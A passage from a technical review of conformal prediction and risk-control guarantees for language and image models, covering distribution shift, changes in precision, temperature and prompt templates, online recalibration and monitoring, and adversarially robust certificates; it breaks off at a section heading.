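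The loss adds to the target, so it matters most for strict certificates. A distance of 0.02 raises a 5% certificate to 7% and a 0.1% certificate to 2.1%.

The theorem also allows the company to give recent cases more weight, as long as it fixes the weights in advance. Suppose each case counts 1% less than the one after it, and the distribution changed abruptly k cases ago. The loss of coverage is then at most 0.99ᵏ, or 37 percentage points after 100 new labelled cases and 5 after 300. The weights therefore help only if new labels keep arriving. In a test on two and a half years of Australian electricity data with a 90% target, these weights raised average coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%.

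The company usually can't compute the bound, because the distances involve correct answers and unlabelled prompts show only how far the prompts have moved. Whole cases have moved at least that far, so unlabelled data can show that the distance is large but never that it is small. With the cheaper model, for example, the prompts hadn't moved at all.

A tighter version of the theorem compares conformal scores instead of whole cases. The distance is often much smaller, because a score is a single number and many changes in the data don't affect it. But these are the scores of the correct answers, so the company would still need labels. For a fixed cutoff and a loss of 0 or 1, the distance between the old and new losses is exactly the change in risk, so anyone who could compute it would already know the new risk. The bound is mainly useful to someone who has other reasons to believe the change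 is small.

### Precision and temperature

Companies often change how they run a model without retraining it. They may store its weights at lower precision to save memory (quantization), or change the temperature, which controls how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on its most likely answers. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested how these changes affect conformal prediction. They ran eight models on four benchmarks at every combination of three levels of precision and four temperatures.

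The table shows coverage when the deployed model used 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, the lowest tested. The target coverage was 90%, and each figure is an average over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Calibrated on the deployed setting | Calibrated on another setting (average) | Calibrated on another setting (worst) | Calibrated on all settings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% |
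| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, which tests commands for mobile phones, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. Pooling didn't solve the problem, because the guarantee for a threshold calibrated on a mixture of settings holds only for that mixture.

Changing the temperature can do this. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the correct one a probability of 20%. Its score, one minus that probability, is 0.80. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the correct answer's probability falls to 6% and its score rises to 0.94. A threshold of 0.85 would include the correct answer at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.5. An assistant that abstains below a confidence cutoff has a similar problem, because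 the wrong answer has a probability of 94% instead of 80% and is more likely to pass the cutoff.

A change can also have the opposite effect. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 80%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers that to 67%, and a tight threshold calibrated on confident answers will start to exclude it. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for which changes do harm. With 4-bit weights throughout, coverage on DBpedia-14 under the worst calibration setting, averaged over deployment temperatures, was 22% for one model and 89% for another.

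The results are weaker evidence about precision alone, because most of the mismatched settings also differed in temperature. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports a test of three models, each recalibrated at every level of precision. Average selective risk stayed below the 10% target every time, but the share of questions answered fell, from 29% at 16 bits to 6% at 4 bits for the weakest model.

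If the company doesn't know which setting will be in use, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating a threshold for each candidate setting and using the largest. Coverage is then at least 1 − α under each of those settings and any mixture of them, as with Yang and Jin's union of prediction sets.

This restored the target coverage in nearly every test but made the prediction sets larger. It protects only against settings on the list. For multiple-choice questions, the company can reuse one set of labels for all twelve settings because the correct option stays the same. For free text, each temperature may produce different drafts, and experts would have to mark them all.

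The tested models had at most about 7 billion parameters and are well behind current models, where the size of the drop may differ. The calculation above applies to any system whose score comes from output probabilities.

### A new prompt template

A company can also change the template, which is the set of instructions that surround each question. The same paper on hierarchical risk control tests this on a 4-billion-parameter model answering school science questions. The researchers calibrated a cutoff under a default template, with a 10% limit on the share of shown answers that were wrong, and then changed the template.

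| Template | Wrong among answers shown, old cutoff | Questions answered, old cutoff | Wrong among answers shown, new cutoff | Questions answered, new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

Formal wording made almost no difference, but the reasoning template raised the error rate to twice the permitted level. Recalibration made the certificate valid again, though it nearly halved the number of questions the model answered.

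According to the paper, reasoning prompts spread the model's probability over more options, which raises its doubt scores. This is why the model answered fewer questions under the old cutoff (67%, down from 87% under the default template), but higher doubt scores alone would not make the remaining answers worse. The chance of an error at a given score must have changed too. The result comes from one model on one benchmark, so it gives little idea of how often a new template does this much harm.

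### Filtering another model's claims

Many assistants search for documents and give them to the model along with the question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied Mohri and Hashimoto's claim filter to such systems in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* and tested it on biographies, mathematics problems and questions from Google searches.

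Chen and colleagues first calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without a false claim fell below the target, especially for strict targets and on mathematics. Calibrating on 50 questions answered by Qwen3-4B avoided the mismatch. Some scoring methods seemed to still meet the target after the change of model, but they deleted many more true claims and behaved differently with other open models.

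A second experiment replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones written by another model, at rates of 10%, 25% and 50%. The share of fully factual answers dropped sharply as the rate rose. Even a low rate makes the filter's task much harder. If an answer has ten claims and each has a 10% chance of replacement, 65% of answers contain at least one inserted falsehood, and the filter has to catch every one for the answer to be fully factual.

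Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration answers as well. When the test answers had 25% false claims, factuality was far below the target if the calibration answers had only 10%. Factuality reached the target if the calibration answers had 25% or more, but many more answers came out empty.

Since empty answers count as factual, the overall factuality rate can be high even when many of the other answers contain false claims. If 60% of answers are empty and a quarter of the others contain a false claim, 90% of all answers count as factual. Chen and colleagues recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and how many of those are fully factual.

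Their setup was favourable in that the model always received a document with enough information to answer the question. They didn't test what happens when the search returns irrelevant or outdated documents.

### A small average loss can hide a large one

The changes described so far were visible in average coverage. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, studied a case where the average fell only slightly. For three families of models that match images to written labels (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), they calibrated prediction sets on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, with a 90% coverage target, then applied them to sketches of the same kinds of object.

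Overall coverage was about 86% for all three families, but 10% to 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had 0%. With 50 sketches per class, almost no class with a true coverage of 90% would fall below 70% by chance. Larger models were more accurate but had about the same share of classes below 70%.

The photographs gave little warning of which classes would fail. Coverage on sketches followed the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, with a correlation of about 0.7. Its correlation with accuracy on photographs was only 0.14 for CLIP. Sharma and Dutta tried several repairs, with these results for CLIP:

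| Calibration | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| A threshold per class from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Scores realigned using unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| A threshold per class from labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Using the unlabelled sketches restored average coverage but didn't improve coverage for the worst class. Raising the overall target to 99.9% didn't solve the problem either. The worst class had 31% coverage, even though the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels.

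Only labelled sketches from every class helped. With 15 labels per class (15,000 in total), coverage for the worst class reached about 53%. With five or fewer per class, the method had to return every possible answer.

### Why unlabelled data isn't enough

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that this need for labels is a general limit. Suppose the new images include neat sketches and rough ones. In one world, only neat sketches show violins. In another, some of the rough ones do too, and those are hard for the model to recognise. The labelled photographs and the unlabelled sketches are identical in both worlds, so no method that relies on them can tell the worlds apart. To cover violins in the second world, the method has to include "violin" in many of its sets for rough sketches, and it will then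 do the same in the first world, where those extra entries are useless.

The theorem concerns useful sets, since a set of every label always contains the correct one. The company's assistant faces the same problem. If its new traffic includes questions about a drug whose guidance may have changed, the prompts and doubt scores could look the same whether its answers are right or wrong.

The limit also disappears if the company can justify an assumption about what changed. If only the proportions of the classes have changed, and each class looks the same as before, the old thresholds for each class still work. Separate thresholds for each class sometimes help after more complicated changes too. When Han and colleagues calibrated on clip art and tested on photographs, separate thresholds raised coverage in the worst class from 19% to 86%. When they calibrated on one collection of human-movement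 recordings and tested on another, coverage in the worst class was close to zero with or without separate thresholds. They found no statistic from the old thresholds that would have predicted whether separate thresholds would help.

Their own method sets a threshold from newly labelled examples of each class. For the guarantee to hold for all K classes at once, the minimum number of labels per class comes from the earlier formula for clean cases, with δ/(2K) in place of δ. At 90% coverage and 95% confidence, 60 classes need 74 labels each, or 4,440 in total, and 1,000 classes need 101 each, or about 101,000 in total.

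At those minimums, the sets are still large. In a test on recognising 60 human actions, they were 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large with 149, as the sets from ordinary calibration on the same labels. Ordinary calibration doesn't promise coverage for all classes at once. Halving the amount by which coverage may exceed its target takes about four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

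### Assuming a limit on the change

A company without new labels can still get a guarantee if it assumes that the change is not too large. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) choose a measure of the difference between two distributions and a radius ρ. They then construct prediction sets that meet the coverage target, apart from a small finite-sample correction, for every distribution within that radius of the calibration data. These distributions, which form a divergence ball, can differ from the calibration data both in the prompts and in the chance of failure on a given prompt.

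One such measure is the chi-squared divergence. Let w be the probability of a case after the change divided by its probability before. The divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the old distribution. If the old risk is a, the highest risk within radius ρ is

a + √(ρ · a(1 − a)).

The company can therefore protect itself by calibrating to a stricter target. To keep the risk at 5% or less after the change, it would need these targets:

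| Radius ρ | Target before the change | Wrong answers allowed among 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 49 |
| 0.01 | 3.2% | 31 |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 12 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1 |

The earlier change in the prompt mixture has a divergence of 0.95, so protecting against it in this way would allow about one wrong answer. Reweighting was far less strict because it used the known direction of the change, whereas the ball covers every direction, including one in which the system fails on all the additional prompts.

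*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) makes the related criticism that the method of Cauchois and colleagues does not distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in the outcomes for given inputs. It shows that treating them separately gives more efficient prediction sets. The company can measure the change in topics without labels, so it could reserve the assumption for the change in failure rates.

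The guarantee fails if the true change is larger than the radius ρ, and the calibration data can't show how large the next change will be. Cauchois and colleagues propose a method for estimating a plausible radius, but they describe the method as heuristic. Unlabelled deployment data can show that the radius is too small but can't confirm that it is large enough, for the same reason as with total variation distance. The company could label samples from before and after its past updates and use the largest change it finds as the radius, but it would still be assuming that the next update won't cause a larger one.

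Even a careful operator would find it hard to justify a radius of zero. Cauchois and colleagues cite a project that rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Published models lost between 3% and 15% accuracy on one and more than 11% on the other.

A large radius is easier to defend but may make the system less useful. A fall in coverage from 90% to 51%, like the worst average on MMLU-Pro, implies a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.7. Keeping coverage at 90% throughout a ball of that radius would require calibrating to about 99.5%, and the prediction sets would have to be large enough for that level even if the temperature never changed.

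## Can monitoring and recalibration keep a guarantee valid in use?

A company that keeps checking answers after launch can tighten or loosen the cutoff as results come in, so it doesn't have to guess how large the next change will be. The best-known rule for doing this is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*.

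### Adjusting the cutoff after each outcome

The rule replaces the fixed target α with a working level that changes over time. For each new prompt, the company calculates the cutoff as before but aims for the working level instead of α. Once it knows the outcome, it updates the level:

new level = old level + γ(α − err).

Here err is 1 if the prompt ended in a failure and 0 otherwise, and γ is a fixed step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a 5% target, each failure then lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.025, so 19 successes cancel one failure. A withheld answer counts as a success.

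When we add up the updates over T prompts, all the intermediate levels cancel. This leaves

final level − starting level = γ(αT − number of failures),

and dividing by γT gives

failure rate = α + (starting level − final level)/(γT).

The level never falls as far as −γ. Each failure lowers it by less than γ, and when it is negative the assistant withholds everything, so there are no failures and the level rises again. If α₁ is the starting level, the failure rate is therefore at most α + (α₁ + γ)/(γT).

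For prediction sets, there is also a limit on how far the error rate can fall below α, because a level above 1 produces an empty set, which always misses. The error rate therefore differs from α in either direction by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). An assistant's error rate can stay further below its target, because showing every answer doesn't force it to make mistakes.

Suppose the company starts at 5% with γ = 0.005 and serves 10,000 prompts. The failure rate can exceed 5% by at most 0.055/50, or 0.11 percentage points, which means at most 511 failures. Over the first 1,000 prompts, the limit on the failure rate is 6.1%. The derivation uses no probability, so these limits hold for any sequence of prompts, even if the users, the model and the correct answers all change.

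The rule also reacts quickly. When the pharmacy traffic raises the failure rate to 12.6%, the working level falls by almost 2 points within about 50 prompts. Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a 90% coverage target. During the 2008 financial crisis, coverage for Fannie Mae fell far below the target with a fixed level but stayed close to it with the adaptive rule. They showed results for four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

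### What the long-run average leaves out

Suppose users ask easy questions for a while and the assistant answers 1,000 prompts without a failure. The working level rises from 5% to 30%, and the cutoff loosens. If the questions then become hard, the next 500 prompts can include 85 failures, a rate of 17%, before the level drops below zero. The failure rate over all 1,500 prompts is 5.7%, which is within the limit but doesn't help the people who asked the hard questions. A larger step size shortens these periods of high failure but makes the cutoff vary more from prompt to prompt.

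A method can even meet the long-run target without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that returns the largest possible set a fraction 1 − α of the time and the smallest the rest of the time. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a similar "Trivial Predictor" among its baselines. The company could similarly withhold every answer for 19 days and show every answer on the 20th. With equal traffic each day, at most 5% of prompts would fail.

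*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) argues that long-run coverage doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that a guarantee for each moment requires some assumption about the stream. Even if every prompt has a failure probability of exactly 5%, chance will sometimes push the failure rate to date above 5%. Preventing this with strict limits on the running total can require larger prediction sets, according to *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026).

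The average over time is also an average over people. In the running example, 60% of dose questions fail, but the overall failure rate is 4.7%. Because the overall rate is below the target, adaptive conformal inference would slowly loosen the cutoff.

### Giving more weight to similar prompts

One possible improvement is to calibrate each cutoff mainly on past prompts that resemble the current one. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested a rule that weights past prompts by the similarity of their embeddings to the current prompt's, relies more on recent prompts when the current one is unfamiliar, and updates the working level after each outcome.

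They prove that the long-run limit is the same for every choice of weights. The derivation above shows why, since it uses only the updates and the fact that a negative level rules out failures. A company therefore can't use long-run coverage to tell a good weighting scheme from a bad one. Opoku and Banahene instead compared failure rates in the 150 prompts after each abrupt change, with a target of 10%:

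| Method | Simulated streams | Toxicity of GPT-2's text |
|---|---|---|
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| PromptShift-CRC without updates to the level | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| Recent prompts weighted equally, with updates | 8.8% | 10.0% |

The updates made the largest difference. Similarity weights gave no consistent gain over a simple window of recent prompts, and on the toxicity data a longer window, at 9.3%, did slightly better than PromptShift-CRC. When Opoku and Banahene compared equally strict methods, PromptShift-CRC differed from simple windows by at most about half a percentage point. Its one advantage was that it avoided the worst window without anyone having to choose a length. A later method by Gibbs and Candès, which combines several step sizes, did as well or better in most settings.

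The experiments used small, old models, but one experiment shows that a method can meet its long-run target rate and still be of little use. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 60% of questions correctly on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Every online method met the 10% target, but each flagged at least 99.9% of questions for intervention, such as abstention or review.

Opoku and Banahene also derive a limit on the failure probability for the next prompt. At the typical effective sample size on MMLU, the allowance for sampling error alone adds 11.5 points to the working level. The limit also includes a term for drift, which the company can't calculate from its data.

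### Monitoring by betting

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the cutoff but does not test whether the current risk is acceptable. Anytime-valid monitoring tests this, with a statistical guarantee that holds at all times simultaneously, however often the company checks the results. An ordinary binomial test has no such guarantee. If the company repeated it after every answer and stopped at the first pass, an unsafe system would have many chances to pass by luck.

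The monitor works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the failure rate is below 5%. Before each outcome it chooses a stake λ, using only past results. Afterwards it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(0.05 − loss). With a stake of 0.5, a success multiplies wealth by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1,

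and at any higher failure rate it is below 1. The wealth of a monitor watching an unsafe system is therefore a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value is never higher than its current value.

By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the company issues a certificate only when the wealth reaches 20, an unsafe system has at most a 5% chance of ever getting one.

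At a stake of 0.5, this takes 122 successes in a row, and each failure cancels the gain from about 26 successes. At the largest allowed stake, it takes only 59, the same as the minimum for a fixed sample, but a single failure permanently reduces the wealth to zero.

Kotte also describes the reverse bet, which gains wealth when the system fails and can serve as an alarm. A system whose failure rate always stays within its 5% limit has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm. If the failure rate jumps to 12.6%, a well-chosen stake would trigger it after roughly 70 checked prompts.

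A certificate from the first kind of bet is evidence that the risk was below 5% for at least part of the monitoring period, but the system may have become less safe since then. The company has to either assume that a cutoff stays safe once it has passed the test or restart the test from time to time.

Each restart uses up some of the confidence error δ, just as testing another cutoff does. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) therefore gives the j-th period a share 6/(π²j²) of δ. The first period gets 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%, and the total never exceeds 100%. For a single cutoff and δ = 0.05, the twelfth period then needs at least 165 clean cases, instead of the 59 needed with all of δ.

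### Two tests on changed data

Kotte calibrated cutoffs on one dataset and applied them to another, for example moving from news articles to social media posts. The target in each of the 16 transfers was an average loss of 10% among the outputs shown. Average losses before any abstention ranged from 40% to 84%, so by the abstention floor, any method that met the target had to withhold at least a third of the outputs.

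A fixed cutoff missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers. Adaptive conformal inference, at each of seven step sizes, also missed it on 14. When either method met the target, the system showed almost nothing.

The adaptive result is weak evidence about the method itself. As Kotte prints the update, an error lowers the confidence an output needs to be shown, when a correction would raise it. The results are consistent with this. In half of the transfers, the rule withheld at most 10% of outputs even though the average loss was at least 45%.

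A correct update would probably also have missed Kotte's target, because the rule controls joint risk and the target was for selective risk, which is higher when the system withholds outputs.

Kotte's anytime-valid monitor had no violations on the same 16 transfers because it showed no outputs. It keeps an upper bound on the average loss at each cutoff and shows outputs only at a cutoff whose bound is within the target, and no cutoff qualified on any transfer. It was more useful on easier data. In one data-extraction task, it showed 65% of the outputs, none with an error. On news text, with a looser target of 40%, it showed 97% of the outputs at an average loss of 26%.

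Khosravi and Huo designed their method for organisations, such as hospitals, that must keep failures below an agreed share of released answers at all times. The method runs a separate betting process for each of 15 candidate cutoffs and uses the loosest cutoff that has passed. They tested it ten times on each of 16 streams of medical and mathematics questions in unfavourable orders, such as easy questions followed by hard ones. In this table, a stream counts as violated if the failure rate among released answers exceeded the limit in any of the ten runs.

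| Method | Streams violated | Streams with no answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Huo's method | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 |
| Releasing every answer | 16 | 0 |

On more than half of the streams, the method avoided violations by refusing to act. Khosravi and Huo describe it as non-refusing in every test, which doesn't match this result. Refusal may have been right where no cutoff was safe, but the hospital would then have no working assistant. On eight benchmarks without the unfavourable orders, the method released about half of the answers on average and had no violations. The test with unfavourable orders was also harsh on adaptive conformal inference, which guarantees only a long-run average.

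Even the betting method doesn't keep the observed failure rate below the target at all times. Its theorem allows an excess that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers released. In a test on mathematics problems with a 40% target, the running failure rate reached 57.7% in at least one run. Khosravi and Huo didn't count this as a violation because it was within the allowed excess.

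### Late, partial and missing feedback

All these methods require labels showing which answers were wrong, and in many deployments those labels arrive late. Suppose experts label each answer only after the assistant has served another 1,000 prompts. As many as 1,000 wrong answers can go out before adaptive conformal inference adjusts, so the limit on the failure rate over the first 10,000 prompts rises from 5.1% to about 15%. Khosravi and Huo's monitor can queue answers and update its wealth when the labels arrive, but the company has to wait longer for a certificate.

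A company may also get labels only for the answers it shows. It can then still track joint risk, since a withheld answer never counts as a failure, but it can't tell whether a looser cutoff would be safe, because it doesn't know whether the withheld answers were right. Khosravi and Huo's method stays valid in this situation but can't move to a looser cutoff. Adaptive conformal inference can get stuck if the company uses it to control selective risk and updates the level only after shown answers. Once a run of errors pushes the level below zero, the assistant stops showing answers, so it never gets the feedback it would need to start again.

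Kotte proves that no tuning can fix this if the system may change in any way at any time. Suppose a rule must guarantee that, with high probability, the failure rate among shown answers will never exceed 5%. An opponent can wait for the first answer the rule shows and make it wrong, so the failure rate is immediately 100%. Only a rule that shows no answers can meet the guarantee.

Kotte presents this as a limit on rules that use labels only for shown answers, and recommends labelling the withheld ones too. But the argument also applies to a rule that uses every label, because each answer must be shown or withheld before its outcome is known. Labels for withheld answers help when the next prompts resemble recent ones, but they can't protect against a change that begins with the next answer.

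Feedback from complaints misses the failures that users don't notice. If users report a tenth of all failures, a rule that holds complaints at 5% of prompts allows a true failure rate of 50%. People who get a wrong dose from the assistant may never find out, so the rule could treat dose questions as one of its safest topics.

Random audits avoid this bias. The company sets each answer's chance of being audited before seeing the outcome, and includes withheld answers if it wants to know whether it could loosen the cutoff. Khosravi and Huo prove that their betting process remains valid if each audited result is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of being audited. If the company audits 10% of answers at random, each audited result counts ten times, and the upper limit on the expected time to a certificate also grows tenfold.

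They tested this on mathematics problems with a 40% target, in 20 runs of 2,000 problems each. With every answer checked, the first certificate came after 70 problems on average, and the system released 93% of its answers. With 10% audits, the first certificate came after 705 problems, and the system released 47%. The number of runs with a violation rose from 1 to 6. With so few runs, chance could explain that difference, but the results don't support the claim that sparse audits are equally safe in practice.

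Auditing only a fraction of traffic also delays the alarm. At a failure rate of 12.6%, the alarm takes roughly 70 checked prompts to go off. If the company audits 10% of its traffic, about 90 prompts will have failed by then, and if it audits 1%, about 880 will have.

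## What is left of a certificate when inputs are chosen to cause failure?

Suppose the company improves its assistant until it can certify that at most 0.01% of prompts from its ordinary traffic, or one in 10,000, end in a wrong answer. This takes about 30,000 labelled prompts without a failure. Someone who wants the assistant to fail still needs only one prompt that causes a wrong answer, however rare such prompts are in ordinary traffic.

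The certificate bounds the average loss over a source of prompts. An attacker looks for the prompt with the largest loss, and that loss can be 1 even if the average is 0.0001. If the traffic consisted of a trillion equally common prompts, 100 million of them could fail every time without violating a certified bound of 0.0001. Prompts that never occur in ordinary traffic don't affect the average, so all of them could fail too.

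The certificate also does not measure how easily someone can find a failing prompt. At a risk of 0.01%, drawing prompts at random from the traffic would take about 10,000 tries on average. A search guided by the assistant's answers could take ten tries or a million at the same risk, and once one person has found a failing prompt, anyone can copy it.

### Choosing a prompt after seeing the answers

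Choosing inputs by their outcome breaks exchangeability, even when every candidate comes from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose someone tests a system that has the original 5% certificate on 100 ordinary prompts, each exchangeable with the calibration set, and keeps one that failed. If the risk is 5% and the prompts are independent, at least one will almost certainly fail, so this person will nearly always have a failing prompt to keep.

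The earlier remedies for changed traffic don't solve this problem. Reweighting fails because a prompt invented to cause a failure may have had almost no probability in the old traffic. Assuming a limit on how much the traffic changes doesn't help either, because an attacker can exceed it. If the attacker sends only a prompt that used to make up one in a billion requests, the chi-squared divergence from the old traffic is about a billion, far above any limit that would leave the assistant useful.

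Adaptive conformal inference does better because its limit on the long-run failure rate holds even if an attacker picks every prompt, as long as the company sees each failure. But with a 5% target, hostile prompts that make up less than 5% of traffic could all succeed if other prompts rarely fail. Each success also tightens the cutoff for everyone else.

A guarantee for every possible prompt would also cover an attacker's prompts, but no useful method can derive such a guarantee from calibration data alone. Robust methods therefore also rely on a proof that the model's score can't change much when the input changes slightly.

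### Calibrating for the worst permitted change

Adversarially robust conformal prediction keeps the coverage guarantee when someone alters an input within fixed limits. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, describe the usual setting, in which the calibration data are clean and an attacker may alter each new input. The procedure has three steps:

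1. Fix the set of allowed changes. For images, this is usually every image within a distance r of the original, where the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values.
2. Prove a limit, M, on how far an answer's score can move within that set.
3. Calibrate on the worst score that each calibration image could receive. If M is the same for every image, this means raising the usual threshold q to q + M.

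*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) proves that the larger set contains the correct answer for altered images at least as often as the ordinary set does for clean ones. If the correct answer scores at most q on the clean image, it scores at most q + M on the altered one, so the larger set still contains it.

One way to find M is with a Lipschitz constant. A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the score has a constant of 2 and r is 0.05, M is 0.1. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid but usually very loose bound. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, therefore use networks designed to have a constant of 1. They note that most deep networks have a finite constant,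 except those built on attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models.

Randomized smoothing works with any model. It adds random noise to the input before the model sees it. Two similar images produce overlapping ranges of noisy copies, so the model's average behaviour on them can't differ much. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and an event, such as the correct answer passing the threshold, has probability p on noisy copies of the clean image. On noisy copies of any image within distance r, its probability is at least

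Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 90%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the bound is 78%.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski apply this bound directly to the coverage probability in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025). They add noise once to each image and calibrate to a stricter target, chosen so that coverage stays at 90% after the worst permitted change. The table gives that target, calculated from the formula, and their average set size on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten possible labels. The noise level σ was 0.5.

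| Radius r | Target on noisy clean images | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 10 |

These changes are small, since an attacker limited to a distance of 0.25 can shift every colour value in such an image by about one step on the usual 256-level scale. In the last row, the sets contain every label because a target of 99.7% needs about 370 calibration images and the experiment used about 205.

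The same paper extends the method to conformal risk control. If the company's assistant labelled images, the company would have to aim for 1.6% on noisy images to protect a 5% target at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, which would allow 14 failures among 999 instead of 49.

Early smoothing methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this to about 150. With a single copy, processing 5,000 photographs took under three minutes, while a method that produced prediction sets of similar size took almost six hours.

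ImageNet has 1,000 labels. At a radius of 0.02, Massena and colleagues' sets contained 111 labels on average, while the smoothing method they compared against returned all 1,000. The single-copy method later averaged 14 labels at three times that radius, but with a different network. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) still describes the original smoothing method's sets as often too large.

Some published guarantees have also been wrong. The original smoothing method estimated an average over noisy copies but treated the estimate as exact. When Yan and colleagues allowed for the estimation error, the method returned every label on all three of their image benchmarks. They then changed the score, which reduced the sets to 2.3 labels out of 10, 18 out of 100 and 59 out of 1,000.

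Massena and colleagues found another error, in a published bound on how far an attack can lower the coverage of ordinary conformal sets. Their corrected bound requires a second labelled sample, separate from the calibration set. It holds for all attack sizes at once, so a developer can keep the small ordinary sets and report how much coverage an attack of each size could remove.

Robust coverage is still an average over the clean inputs that attackers alter. With a 90% target, the method may fail on one clean image in ten, and an attacker who can also choose the image may choose one of those. The single-copy method's coverage is also an average over the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an adversary can break this coverage if the noise is fixed, so the system has to draw new noise for each input.

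### Cheaper certificates with an average guarantee

Smoothing can also certify a single prediction. The model classifies many noisy copies of an image, and if a large enough majority agree, no change within distance r can alter the majority vote. This guarantee applies to that particular image rather than to an average over images, with a small allowance for sampling error. Certifying each image can take 2,000 runs of the model.

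Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of those runs with a proxy that approves a prediction if the model is confident enough on one noisy copy. To set the confidence cutoff, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 calibration images. The proxy can wrongly approve only images that the full certificate rejects, so they choose the loosest cutoff at which it approves such images rarely enough. The calibration images need no labels, because the method tests whether the prediction changes.

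Conformal risk control then bounds the false-approval rate, the probability that an attacker changes a prediction and the proxy approves it anyway. For ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, with a limit of 5%, the results were:

| Method | Images certified | Model runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 | For each image |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 | On average |
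| Proxy, then full certificate if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 | On average |

The proxy uses 50 of its 51 runs to produce the label and only one for the certificate. The measured false-approval rate was 2.3%. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy certified 29% of images, compared with 55% for the full certificate. At 0.75, the basic proxy could certify no images because the limit was too strict for such a small calibration set.

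The saving comes from giving up the guarantee for each image. The false-approval rate can exceed 5% for some classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues also assume the attacker doesn't control which clean inputs arrive. Both kinds of certificate certify that an answer is stable, so a model can receive one for a wrong answer it gives consistently. The full certificate covered 70.1% of the images, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly classified.

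They also tested the proxy on a small language model that sorts news stories into four topics, where an attacker may insert a limited number of tokens. With one insertion, the full certificate covered 89% of stories and the proxy 71%. With five, coverage fell to 15% and 4.5%. The 5% limit counts false approvals as a share of all inputs, so at five insertions it would have held even if every approval had been false. The measured rate of false approvals was 3.3% of all stories, or almost three-quarters of those the proxy approved.

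### Why text is harder

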